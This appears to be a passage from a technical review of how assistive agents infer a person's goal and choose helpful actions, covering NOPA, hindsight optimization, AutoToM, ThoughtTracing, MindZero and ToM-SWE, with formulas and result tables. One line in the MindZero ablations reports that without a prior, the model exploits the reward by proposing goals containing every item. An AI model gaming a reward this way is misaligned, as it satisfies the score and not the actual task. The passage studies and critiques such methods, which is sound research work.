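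With graded likelihoods, taking the same apple would distort the inference less. If that action has a likelihood of 0.05 for someone setting the table and 0.9 for someone stocking the fridge, the probability of table-setting falls from 90% to 33%. If the person then takes a fork, which has a likelihood of 0.6 for setting the table and 0.05 for stocking the fridge, the probability of table-setting rises back to 86%.

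NOPA can recover too. When the person takes a fork, that rules out both remaining fridge hypotheses, and the program immediately draws 20 new ones. If the person's next few actions fit the wrong goal, the helper can't detect the error, which then lasts longer, but never beyond the 15-step limit. Drawing new hypotheses discards everything the program had learned from the person's actions, except what shows in the state of the flat.

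Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, measured how much a helper's early commitment to one goal delays a person whose behaviour is noisy. A simulated person had to reach one of several rooms behind locked doors, while a helper fetched keys and opened doors. The person sometimes took a random action, and the researchers counted the steps to the goal. One helper kept a probability for every goal, using softmax over cost differences. Two others settled on a single goal, one after six actions and the other once a goal's probability passed a threshold, and never reconsidered. Another did no goal recognition and treated all goals as equally likely throughout.

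| Chance of a random action | No helper | Keeps probabilities | No goal recognition | Commits after six actions | Commits at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.6 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 42.5 |
| 0.1 | 63.6 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| 0.2 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| 0.3 | 90.6 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.4 | 112.5 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.5 | 143.8 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 93.1 | 87.1 |

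With as few as 10% random actions, both committing helpers did worse than the one that didn't try to recognize the goal. The exception is the threshold helper at 0.4, which oddly needed fewer steps than at 0.3. Otherwise, the helper that kept probabilities did best, though it needed only about one to four fewer steps than the one without goal recognition. Random actions should affect NOPA less than the committing helpers because it draws new goals.

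NOPA's simulations are an easy test of this weakness, because the same planner predicts the person's actions and controls the simulated person. Real people are a harder case, but in an experiment with only ten participants, NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person, so ordinary human irregularity evidently did not severely impair the filter. However, the participants had a set household task and little reason to do anything else.

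Grading the likelihoods would take more computation. Checking whether an action is in a list of 15 steps takes almost none, but to judge how bad an unexpected action is for a given goal, the program has to plan again from there. The robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the computation manageable by comparing the direction of the person's joystick commands with the movement that each goal would require. It continuously adjusts the weight of each goal, while a language model proposes new goals as the scene changes. If the person's commands match none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to the person. NOPA has no equivalent step. When all its hypotheses fail, it draws 20 more from the same network, even if that network would never propose the true goal.

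## Choosing a helpful action while the goal is uncertain

After inferring a probability for each possible goal, the helper still has to decide what to do. In an invented example, the person has just taken a clean fork, and the helper assigns a probability of 0.45 to setting the kitchen table, 0.45 to setting the coffee table, and 0.10 to something that needs no plate. A plate would very probably be useful, but the helper doesn't know which table to put it on.

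### Acting on the likeliest goal, or waiting

The simplest rule is to treat the most likely goal as the true one and plan for it. Here the helper would have to pick one of the tables arbitrarily and would be wrong 55% of the time. The rule also treats a goal with probability 0.45 the same as one with probability 0.95. If the estimates shift a little after each of the person's moves, the helper may change direction halfway across the room while carrying the plate.

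Many systems avoid such mistakes by waiting to help until their confidence in one goal passes a threshold. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested such a method in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, using a robot arm that held a fork. Participants used a joystick to steer the fork towards one of three bites of food. The program added its own movements only once it was confident which bite the person wanted, and it measured confidence by how close the fork was to the nearest bite.

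For 69% of the time, the program was not confident enough to help, and it first helped after 29.4 seconds on average. By then people had finished the hardest part, turning the fork to point down with a joystick that controlled only two directions of movement at a time. One participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me". Every bite required the fork to point down, so the program could have helped with this from the start without knowing which bite the person wanted.

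The plate is a similar case. While each of the two tables has a probability of 0.45, a helper that needs a probability of 0.8 before acting on a goal does nothing, even though there is a 0.9 probability that the person needs a plate.

### Averaging over the goals

Fern and colleagues rate each action by its average value over all the goals:

H(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*g*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)

The sum runs over every goal *g*. *Q* is the total reward the helper can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible for goal *g*. The helper takes the action with the highest average. In the example, the values might look like this, in steps saved compared with waiting (these numbers are invented too):

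| Action | Kitchen table (0.45) | Coffee table (0.45) | No plate needed (0.10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on the kitchen table | 20 | −10 | −10 | 3.5 |
| Hand a plate to the person | 15 | 15 | −3 | 13.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever table is the goal, putting the plate in the right place would save more than handing it over. A helper that plans for a single goal would therefore never hand over the plate, even though doing so saves by far the most on average.

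Javdani and colleagues use the same calculation, which other researchers had earlier named hindsight optimization. They had already applied it to sharing control of a robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). How much the method helps depends on the situation as well as on the probabilities. When the robot's hand is midway between two objects that are equally likely to be the goal, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the program does little. When both objects are ahead of the hand, the program moves it forward at once. The calculation takes little computing time because the program solves an ordinary problem with a known goal for each candidate and averages the results. For the robot arm, it could do this 50 times a second.

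In the feeding test, people using the averaging method needed 18.5 seconds in total, less than the time the threshold method took to start helping. The threshold method was not significantly faster than the joystick without help. Participants felt less in control with the averaging method but still ranked it above the threshold method.

The results were more mixed when the robot worked alongside the person instead of sharing control of one arm. In a gift-wrapping task with 28 participants, the person tied ribbons round four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two could not easily work on the same box at once. The threshold robot waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's next, then chose a different one and never reconsidered. Collisions, defined as the robot's hand coming within 8 cm of the person's, took up 0.44% of the time with the threshold robot and never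 occurred with the averaging robot. But the averaging robot moved more slowly because it constantly replanned, and the task took 65.9 seconds with it, compared with 60.6 with the threshold robot. With a robot that made no predictions and stamped the boxes in a fixed random order, the task took only 58.6 seconds.

Instead of averaging over the possible goals, a helper can draw one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and follow the best plan for it. Zhang and colleagues write their helper's policy in this form. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared the two methods on puzzles with locked doors. In some puzzles, the most efficient plan for the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach. Averaging kept both goals within reach and was safer than drawing one at random. But in the one puzzle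 where the goal inference was wrong, averaging failed, and the random draw sometimes produced the right help by luck.

### No value in finding out

The averaging rule is flawed because it assigns no value to finding out the goal. By definition, each *Q* value is calculated as if the helper will act perfectly for that goal from the next step on, which it could do only if it knew the goal by then. If the helper could spend one step asking "Which table?", the rule would count that step as wasted, because the calculation treats the answer as arriving anyway.

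Fern and colleagues accept this because the person keeps acting, and each action reveals something about the goal. Javdani and colleagues agree, and add that deliberate information gathering could be unpleasant. To gather information, their robot would have to move the fork to wherever the person's next command would best distinguish the goals, which might be away from the food. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend the approximation to a person and helper who reason about each other. They call it optimistic in general, but prove that it is exact if both can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, because a single move then identifies the goal.

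Fern and colleagues also measured how much a helper gains by looking further ahead. In one of their games, the person crosses a grid in which every cell has four doors, and the helper tries to open the right door in advance. With simulated people based on earlier players, the averaging rule saved 54% of the person's actions. Searching three steps ahead raised this to 62%, but each decision then took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In a cooking game, the savings rose only from 64% to 65%. Neither game let the helper ask questions, so these results don't show how useful asking would be.

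Assuming perfect help later can also make the helper underestimate what is lost by waiting. In the cooking game, 12 participants each prepared dishes from a list of eight, while the helper could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but not pour them, because nobody could undo that. One version of the helper used the averaging rule described above. It tended to wait until one recipe was clearly the likeliest, and it saved 54% of the participants' actions. Another version calculated each value as though the helper would act once and leave everything else to the person. It stepped in earlier and saved 64%. The first version probably waited because it assumed it would soon know the recipe and could do all the work then, so it calculated little loss from doing nothing now. The second version's assumption is just as false, but it makes the helper count a missed chance to help as a loss.

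For one restricted class of problems, Fern and colleagues proved that a short-sighted rule is nearly as good as knowing the goal. Before each of the person's actions, the helper offers to make one action easier. It chooses the action that suits the goals with the highest total starting probability, counting only goals that are still possible. If the person does something else, this rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With 661 equally likely goals, the number in NOPA's household tasks, this can happen at most nine times, because 661 lies between 2⁹ and 2¹⁰.

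The proof holds only if an unhelpful offer leaves the person no worse off. Opening the wrong door in the grid game meets this condition, but putting a plate on the wrong table doesn't, because the person may have to move it. A household helper therefore needs to account for the disturbance it causes.

### How NOPA's planner scores a subgoal

Puig and colleagues gave NOPA a planner that compares subgoals and includes a penalty for disturbing the home. Its candidates are all the facts in the hypothesized goals, in the states the person would pass through on the way to them, and in the state of the flat at the start. For each candidate fact *e*, the planner estimates three quantities:

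- *p*(*e*) is the share of the goal hypotheses that include the fact, either in the goal itself or in the person's predicted plan.
- *L*ₘ(*e*) is the number of steps the person would take to bring it about. The planner uses the earliest step at which the fact appears in any predicted plan, or 100 if it appears only in a final goal.
- *L*ₕ(*e*) is the number of steps the helper would take, which it finds by tree search.

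The value of the subgoal is then

*V*(*e*) = *w*ᵣ *p*(*e*) max(*L*ₘ(*e*) − *L*ₕ(*e*), 0) − *w*꜀ *L*ₕ(*e*) − *w*ₘ [*D*(*s*₀, *ŝ*) − *D*(*s*₀, *s*ₜ)]

The first part is the probable saving for the person, and the second is the helper's effort. In the third part, *D* measures how much two states of the flat differ. The bracket compares the starting state *s*₀ with both the state *ŝ* after the errand and the present state *s*ₜ, which gives the extra disturbance the errand would cause. The weights *w*ᵣ and *w*꜀ are 1, and *w*ₘ (printed as *w*_d in the paper's list of settings) is 5. The helper takes the first action towards the best subgoal, then scores the subgoals again.

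For the plate, with invented step counts, the scores would be:

| Option | Probability | Person's steps | Helper's steps | Extra changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the plate to the person | 0.90 | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 17 − 8 − 5 = 2.3 |
| Put it on the kitchen table | 0.45 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 × 20 − 10 − 5 = −6 |
| Wait | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Handing over the plate scores highest because the person has to hold a plate at some point whichever table they are setting. "The person is holding a plate" therefore appears in the predicted plans for both tables, so its probability is the sum of theirs. If the person then walks to the kitchen table and the probability that they are setting it rises to 0.9, putting the plate there scores 0.90 × 20 − 15 = 3, which is better than handing it over.

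The score works like a probability threshold that depends on the errand. With these step counts, handing over a plate beats waiting only if its probability is above 13/17, or about 0.76. If the plate were two steps away instead of eight, a probability of 0.31 would be enough.

Puig and colleagues observed handovers in their simulations. In one, the simulated person stands next to the fridge, and the helper passes them an apple to put in. The apple's destination is clear here, but the handover is quicker than the helper going to the fridge itself.

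Including facts from the starting state lets the helper put things back. Suppose it has picked up a fork, and the person then puts the last fork they need on the table. Returning the extra fork doesn't save the person any work, but it undoes one change to the flat, which adds 5 to the score. If the drawer is three steps away, returning the fork scores 5 − 3 = 2, so the helper does it. If the drawer is more than five steps away, waiting scores higher.

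The example hides two weaknesses in the formula. Unlike averaging over the goals, it doesn't estimate the harm of a wrong guess. A misplaced plate loses 5 points whether the person can ignore it or has to carry it back across the flat. The estimate of the person's steps is also crude, because NOPA predicts only 15 steps ahead. With the published settings, *L*ₘ is either at most 15 or exactly 100, so the values of 25 and 30 above could not occur. If none of the predicted plans put a plate on the kitchen table within 15 steps, putting one there would score 0.45 × 90 − 15 = 25.5, which makes it well worth the risk under the formula. The planner is therefore much more likely to act on a guess about something the person will do later than about something they are about to do.

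### Online Watch-And-Help

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on Online Watch-And-Help, the version of their household test that has no demonstration. Each goal belongs to one of five tasks, but the helper is not told which.

| Task | Final state | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | One to three places, each with a plate, a fork and a water or wine glass, on the kitchen or coffee table | 12 |
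| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven items, in any mix of plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | Three to seven items, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three portions, each with salmon, an apple and a cupcake or pudding, on the kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and crisps on the coffee table | 1 |

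Nearly all of the 661 goals involve the dishwasher or the fridge, and each of these tasks has a fixed destination. Once the helper recognizes the task, it knows where the items go, but it can still be wrong about which items the person wants and how many. It has to choose between destinations only in the 30 goals for setting the table and preparing a meal.

The researchers trained the network that proposes goals on 6,000 episodes in five flats, and a second version on only 300. They tested on 100 episodes in two other flats, with a limit of 250 steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

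The experiments compared NOPA with helpers that used simpler decision rules. One acted on the goal that the network predicted was most likely, using the planner that had done best in the original Watch-And-Help. Another used NOPA's goal inference, made a plan for each of the 20 hypotheses, and took the most common first action. A third, based on an idea called empowerment, ignored the person's behaviour and pursued the subgoal that was most common across randomly chosen goals. A fourth picked one goal at random at the start and kept to it.

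NOPA gave a higher speedup than all four. Puig and colleagues chart the speedups and give a number for only one, the oracle helper's 1.29. A helper that is already near the plates can more than halve the number of steps because it saves the person the whole walk.

NOPA's lead over the likeliest-goal helper was larger when the network had trained on only 300 episodes, as expected if keeping 20 hypotheses matters most when the best single guess is often wrong. But the two helpers differ in both their inference and their planner, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The helper that took the most common first action is more informative about the planner, because it had the same hypotheses as NOPA and still gave less help. It ignores how much each action would save, so it can choose an action that saves a little under many hypotheses over one that would save a lot under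 a few.

Removing parts of NOPA gave similar results. Replacing the network's proposals with goals drawn uniformly at random reduced the speedup considerably, as did removing the check against the person's actions. Setting *w*ₘ to 0, so that the helper no longer put things back, made little difference to the speedup but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the flat. Someone who lives in the flat would probably care about objects left out of place, but speedup doesn't measure this, so on its own it would miss most of the benefit of this part of the planner.

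### Expected improvement with keys and doors

Shen and colleagues, whose tests with a noisy simulated person came up earlier, choose the helper's actions by the improvement they can expect over all goals. In their grid of locked rooms, each key opens the door of the same colour. The helper rates each subtask *c*, such as fetching a key or opening a door, by its expected payoff:

Payoff(*c*) = Σ P(*g*) [*C*(*g*) − *C′*(*g*, *c*)]

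*C* is the number of steps the person would need to reach goal *g* now, and *C′* is the number they would need if *c* were already done. Picking up a key doesn't by itself shorten the person's route, so its payoff would be zero. The program therefore searches through the subtasks that would become possible next. If the key opens a door and that shortens the route, the program counts the payoff of opening the door toward picking up the key.

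In one example, two possible goals, red and green, each start with a probability of 0.5. The person wants red and, alone, would need 17 steps to fetch the blue key, unlock the blue door and walk to the goal. Their first few steps lead towards the blue key and away from the keys that matter for green, so the probability of red rises to about 0.8. The helper fetches the blue key and opens the door, and the person changes route and arrives after 11 steps, a speedup of 17/11 − 1, or about 0.55. The helper can set off for the key before the goal is clear, because opening a door that helps with only one goal can still be the most useful action.

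The main test had 100 layouts for each number of goals from two to six. The simulated person needed 40.0 steps on average without help. The table shows how many of these steps each helper saved.

| Helper | All layouts | Two goals | Four goals | Six goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff with inferred probabilities | 13.7 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 11.6 |
| Commits to a goal at a threshold | 12.0 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
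| Expected payoff with all goals equally likely | 10.1 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Commits to a goal after six actions | 9.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

With two goals, the threshold helper did as well as the one that averaged over inferred probabilities. With more goals it did worse, because it never reconsidered a choice. Shen and colleagues describe a layout in which the route to the red goal runs close to the green one. As the person heads for red, green looks more likely, so the helper commits to green. The threshold was only 0.05 above an equal share, so with six goals the helper committed at a probability of about 0.22. A higher threshold might have done better, and would not necessarily have left the helper idle, because before committing it used the payoff rule with all goals equally likely.

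The helper that treated all goals as equally likely throughout got about three quarters of the best helper's saving without inferring anything. In Online Watch-And-Help, by contrast, the empowerment helper, which also ignored the person's behaviour, gave little speedup. The difference is probably due to the tasks. With at most six goals, and doors that often lie on the way to several of them, a helper can do something useful without knowing the goal. With hundreds of possible combinations of groceries and crockery, few errands suit most of them. An unnecessary open door also does no harm, whereas a misplaced wine glass can start the kind of tug-of-war that occurred in Watch-And-Help. (The helper can still get in the way in the grid, for instance by carrying off a key the person was about to pick up.)

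Even the best helper saved the person no steps in 35% of the layouts. The simulation also favoured the helper in ways that a home would not. The helper could walk through walls, while the person had to go round and unlock doors. The person always took the shortest route in the main test and found a new one as soon as a door opened. Unlike NOPA's score, the payoff doesn't count the helper's own steps. A door at the far end of the grid can therefore rate higher than a slightly less useful one next to the helper, even if the person will reach the far door before the helper does.

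## Language models as the source of goal hypotheses

Most of the helpers described so far draw their goal hypotheses from a fixed set. Shen and colleagues' helper considers at most six goals, and NOPA's network can only combine objects and destinations from its training. If the person started packing a picnic basket, NOPA could not infer the right goal, no matter how much evidence it had. A language model could propose that goal because it has learned from a great deal of text what people do in kitchens and can write a goal in ordinary words.

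Such goals can be as broad or as detailed as the evidence allows. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a person who asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot considers pasta more likely than rice. Even once the pasta is in the pot, the ingredients in the kitchen still allow several pasta dishes. Patel and Chernova point out that a robot acting unprompted has to define its own goals, which can be more or less abstract.

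A language model can also use common-sense knowledge to estimate which goals are plausible before the person has done anything. It can assign a low prior probability to putting an apple in the dishwasher, or to setting a table with two plates and nine forks, without training on thousands of household episodes.

A language model's probabilities are less dependable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, asked GPT-4o how likely each possible goal was in the mazes that Baker and colleagues had shown to human viewers. Its answers correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.81. In other scenes, where a character with a limited view was looking for a food truck, the correlation was only 0.30 for what the character wanted and 0.04 for what it believed. Each comparison used only six or seven scenes, so the figures are rough, but the drop is large.

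Speed is the other weakness. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, needed more than a minute for each step of a household task. That is too slow to help with a short action like fetching a fork, because the person would already have done it.

### Proposing, scoring and revising hypotheses

Two methods from 2025, ThoughtTracing and AutoToM, keep the structure of inverse planning but use a language model for the parts that used to need a hand-built planner. Liu and colleagues distinguish this kind of model-based inference from prompting, which is meant to draw out abilities the language model already has.

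Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, based ThoughtTracing on particle methods like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for the maze of locked doors. Its hypotheses are sentences, such as "David believes the object might be in the stove". The method works through a written account of what someone did:

1. The language model separates the person's actions from descriptions of the surroundings, and infers what the person noticed at each point.
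2. It writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts, each with a weight of ¼.
3. At every new step, it rewrites each hypothesis to take account of what has happened.
4. If the person has acted, it rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis. It chooses from six phrases, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts these to numbers and rescales them to add up to 1.
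5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program redraws the set, as in the maze method. If the hypotheses have become too similar, the language model rewords them.

The model then writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses at each step. Kim and colleagues found that the six phrases gave better and more stable results than the probabilities the model assigns to its words. But the weights in step 4 come from the latest action alone, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply them by the earlier weights. In ThoughtTracing, earlier evidence carries over only through the account, the wording of the hypotheses, and their occasional redrawing.

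Kim and colleagues tested ThoughtTracing on written questions, including 200 two-choice questions about a person searching a home for an object, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.4% on questions about beliefs but fell from 39.8% to 37.8% on questions about goals. Three other language models also got worse on goals. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, without ThoughtTracing, raised its goal score to 56.1%.

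The goal scores were low because, when a person kept coming across an object without taking it, the models tended to give that object as the person's goal. Inverse planning would lead to the opposite conclusion, since a person who wanted the salmon would have taken it when they first opened the fridge. A helper with the models' bias would keep offering people things they had already passed over.

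AutoToM uses the language model for smaller questions and an ordinary program for the arithmetic. It represents the person as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others. For instance, what the person sees affects their beliefs, and their beliefs and goals affect their actions. The language model proposes a few values for each hidden variable and estimates the probability of each link. The program discards unlikely values and calculates the probability of each answer.

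AutoToM also chooses which variables to include. It starts with as few as possible and scores the network by

*U* = −*H* − 0.02*n*

where *n* is the number of hidden mental variables and *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, *H* is 0 when the program is certain and 0.693 when both are equally likely. The program accepts an answer once *U* reaches −0.693. With three hidden variables, one of two answers therefore needs a probability of about 0.67.

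In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. A network with only her observation and belief gives a probability of 0.50, so *U* is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low. The program then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97 and *U* rises to −0.195.

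The program starts with the last action alone and looks further back if adding variables doesn't help enough. The last action is often sufficient. In another story, a man has been looking for salmon and is about to open the microwave. From that action alone, the program calculates a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is inside, so it can ignore the 22 earlier steps.

On the full set of 600 questions about people searching a home, AutoToM raised GPT-4o's accuracy on goals from 32.3% to 69.3%, and on beliefs from 55.7% to 96.7%. It needed about 18 calls to the language model per question. The score *U* rises with confidence, but the program cannot check whether a confident answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant mental variable.

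### AutoToM as a household helper

Helping someone is harder than answering questions about a finished story, because the helper has to propose the goals itself and keep revising them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested AutoToM on Online Watch-And-Help. They ran 20 episodes three times each, using five episodes from each of the four tasks other than getting snacks.

At every step, the program adds goal hypotheses from the language model until it has 20. It updates their weights by Bayes' rule, then drops every hypothesis with less than 10% of the total weight, which leaves at most ten. NOPA's planner uses the remaining hypotheses to choose the helper's actions.

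AutoToM reached a speedup of 27.7%. A helper that acted on a randomly drawn goal reached 6.3%, but it slowed the simulated person down in half of the episodes. When GPT-4o proposed the goals directly, the speedup varied less than with random goals, but its average was only slightly higher, at 6.8%.

Some of AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o may come from having a memory rather than from Bayesian inference. AutoToM carried its hypotheses forward, while GPT-4o proposed 20 new goals at each step from the current state and action alone. A longer prompt could also have given GPT-4o a memory.

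### Rewarding goals that explain the actions

AutoToM carries its hypotheses forward, but at every step it still has to call a language model to propose new goals and to judge how well each one explains the latest action. MindZero moves most of this work into training, so that a small model can afterwards list several goals and their probabilities in one pass. (The teams overlap, but AutoToM's first author is Zhining Zhang and MindZero's is Shunchi Zhang.)

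During training, the model receives the person's behaviour so far and outputs goals *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues reward it as follows:

*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ [log P(actions | *m*ᵢ) + log P(*m*ᵢ)] − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

The first term in the brackets is high when a goal explains the observed actions, and the second is high when the goal was plausible beforehand. The last sum is the entropy of the probabilities, which rewards the model for spreading them over several goals.

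An invented example shows why the reward must include the entropy. Suppose the model proposes two goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, each with a prior of 0.5. The observed actions have a likelihood of 0.6 under the first goal and 0.2 under the second.

| Probabilities for table and dishwasher | Explanation and plausibility | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
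| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.69 | −1.06 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | −1.48 | 0.56 | −0.92 |

The reward is highest when the model gives the two goals probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the model would do best to put all the probability on the likelier goal. The match with Bayes' rule holds for any set of different goals, so a model that maximises the reward learns to give the same answer as Bayesian inference without carrying it out. The goals have to be different because the formula as written would give a higher reward for listing one good goal twice.

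The formula doesn't include the true goal, so nobody has to label what the person wanted. It needs only recorded behaviour and estimates of the two probabilities in the brackets, the likelihood and the prior. In a simple grid world, a planner estimates the likelihoods and all goals have equal priors. In the household, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates both. There, MindZero relies on the larger model's judgement of how people behave, including any mistakes in it.

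For each situation, the model being trained writes 32 answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. MindZero's household training used only 20 episodes, or 968 time steps, compared with 6,000 episodes for NOPA's network, but its model had the advantage of having already learned from text.

### Speedups with simulated people

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on 16 episodes of Online Watch-And-Help, again from four tasks, and ran each episode three times. All the helpers used NOPA's planner to turn goals into actions, so they differed only in where their goals came from.

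| Source of the goals | Speedup before training (%) | Speedup after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 | – |
| Random goal | −2.2 | – |

Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, was of little use before training. After training on judgements from Qwen3-235B, it did better than every large model, including Qwen3-235B itself, and needed less than a fifth of that model's computation. One likely reason is that judging whether a proposed goal fits someone's actions is easier than thinking of the right goal.

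Llama-3.2-3B gained little. It couldn't write goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that it copied the poor quality of those answers as well as their format.

Removing parts of the method from Qwen3-4B reduced its speedup by different amounts:

- Without the prior, it fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. The model could then exploit the reward by including every available item in the goal, because a goal of that kind explains almost anything the person picks up.
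- With a single hypothesis, it fell to 10.3%, because the helper committed itself before it had enough evidence.
- Without the entropy term, it fell to 5.2%, as the model became too confident in one goal too early.

The last result supports the argument for keeping the probabilities spread out. Strangely, however, a model with several overconfident hypotheses did worse than one with a single hypothesis. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 16 episodes.

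In the grid world, the simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and the helper can carry one of them. MindZero gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two small models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup. Their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept switching direction and never picked anything up before the task ended. GPT-5.2 also scored only 50.7% on two-choice questions about the same kind of grid, which is close to chance, so steadier guesses alone would probably not have been enough.

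The grid results also favour MindZero because only its prompt included the fact that the person always goes to the nearer object first. A fairer test would have given every model this hint.

### Reading the household results

The household ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. MindZero's lead over Gemini-3-Flash is 1.4 percentage points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better with human participants, but the difference was not significant. The improvement from 2.3% to 19.1% is much larger and is better evidence that the training works.

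The large models also ran without extended reasoning, because the helper had to respond in real time. On written questions about people in a home, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.0% to 73.5% but made no difference to Qwen3-235B's. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of models. The results show that a small trained model could match the large models of its time when they had to answer quickly, but not that today's models would still need this training.

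Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM and ThoughtTracing out of the household comparison because they were too slow for real-time help. That was reasonable for a practical system, but it means that the methods most like MindZero were compared with it only on written questions. On those questions, using Qwen3-4B, ThoughtTracing scored 54.5%, AutoToM 54.7% and MindZero 72.7%, and AutoToM needed about 14 times as much computation as MindZero. AutoToM scored 80.2% with Gemini-3-Flash, so a user who could wait for an answer might prefer that version.

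AutoToM reports a higher household speedup for its own method (27.7%) than MindZero does (19.1%), but the two papers used different episodes. AutoToM's episodes may have been easier to help with, since the random-goal helper achieved a speedup of 6.3% in that paper and −2.2% in MindZero.

NOPA's figures also belong in a separate comparison, because MindZero's prompt listed the five types of task and added that all the objects would go to the same place. NOPA's network had to learn from its training episodes which kinds of goal occur, and its tests also included the snack task. The list also removes much of the reason for using a language model. A model that chooses from five tasks, eleven types of object and five destinations never has to generate the picnic basket as a possibility. Online Watch-And-Help can test whether the model estimates probabilities well, but it can hardly test whether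 the model can recognize a goal that nobody anticipated.

According to the paper, training and testing used different flats, but its appendix lists flat 3 for both. This may be a typing error. If it isn't, MindZero had trained in one of the two flats where it was tested.

### Remembering how one person works

All these household helpers start each episode knowing nothing about the person. Someone who works with the same assistant every day would expect it to remember how they like things done. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of memory to a coding agent, a program that edits and runs code for a user. For example, a user who asks for a tool that collects data from websites may not say which software library they prefer, but the agent may find that preference in their earlier sessions.

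ToM-SWE uses one agent to write code and another to understand the user. The second agent keeps complete records of past sessions, a summary of what the user wanted and preferred in each, and an overall profile of their habits. When the coding agent is unsure what the user means, it can consult the second agent, which searches these records and suggests what to do. After the session, the second agent updates the profile. Unlike MindZero, ToM-SWE doesn't calculate how well each possible goal explains the user's actions.

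To test ToM-SWE, Zhou and colleagues rewrote 500 reported software problems as vague requests and paired them with 15 user profiles based on real developers' sessions. A language model played the users, some of whom disliked answering questions and might refuse if the agent asked too many. The standard coding agent solved 18.1% of the problems, and ToM-SWE solved 59.7%. (The paper's introduction still gives 13.5% and 57.4%.) On an earlier test with vague requests but no past sessions, the gain was much smaller, from 51.9% to 63.4%.

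When the coding agent searched the raw records of past sessions without a second agent to interpret them, it did worse than ToM-SWE with all three language models tested. With one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching the records lowered its success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. The second agent added about $0.17 to a session that cost $1.08 on average.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks of their normal work. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions as they were and another 12.1% with changes. The study had no control group, so these figures don't show whether the developers worked faster or wrote better code. Suggestions succeeded much less often when a request gave almost no context. Among 50 suggestions examined more closely, the successful ones typically had a stated confidence of 90% to 95%, while the failures were often nearer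 70%.

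## Training a helper by trial and error

NOPA's planner chooses errands with a scoring formula that Puig and colleagues wrote by hand. A helper trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need such a formula. It practises with a simulated person over many episodes, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The helper may find ways of helping that its designers never thought of, but it can also learn bad habits if the reward or the simulated person doesn't match real life well.

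### From two players to one

In an assistance game, the person and the helper can adapt to each other, so the meaning of an action can change during training. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the helper's belief after an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. If the person starts choosing actions partly to inform the helper, the likelihoods of all their actions change, and the helper has to relearn how to interpret them.

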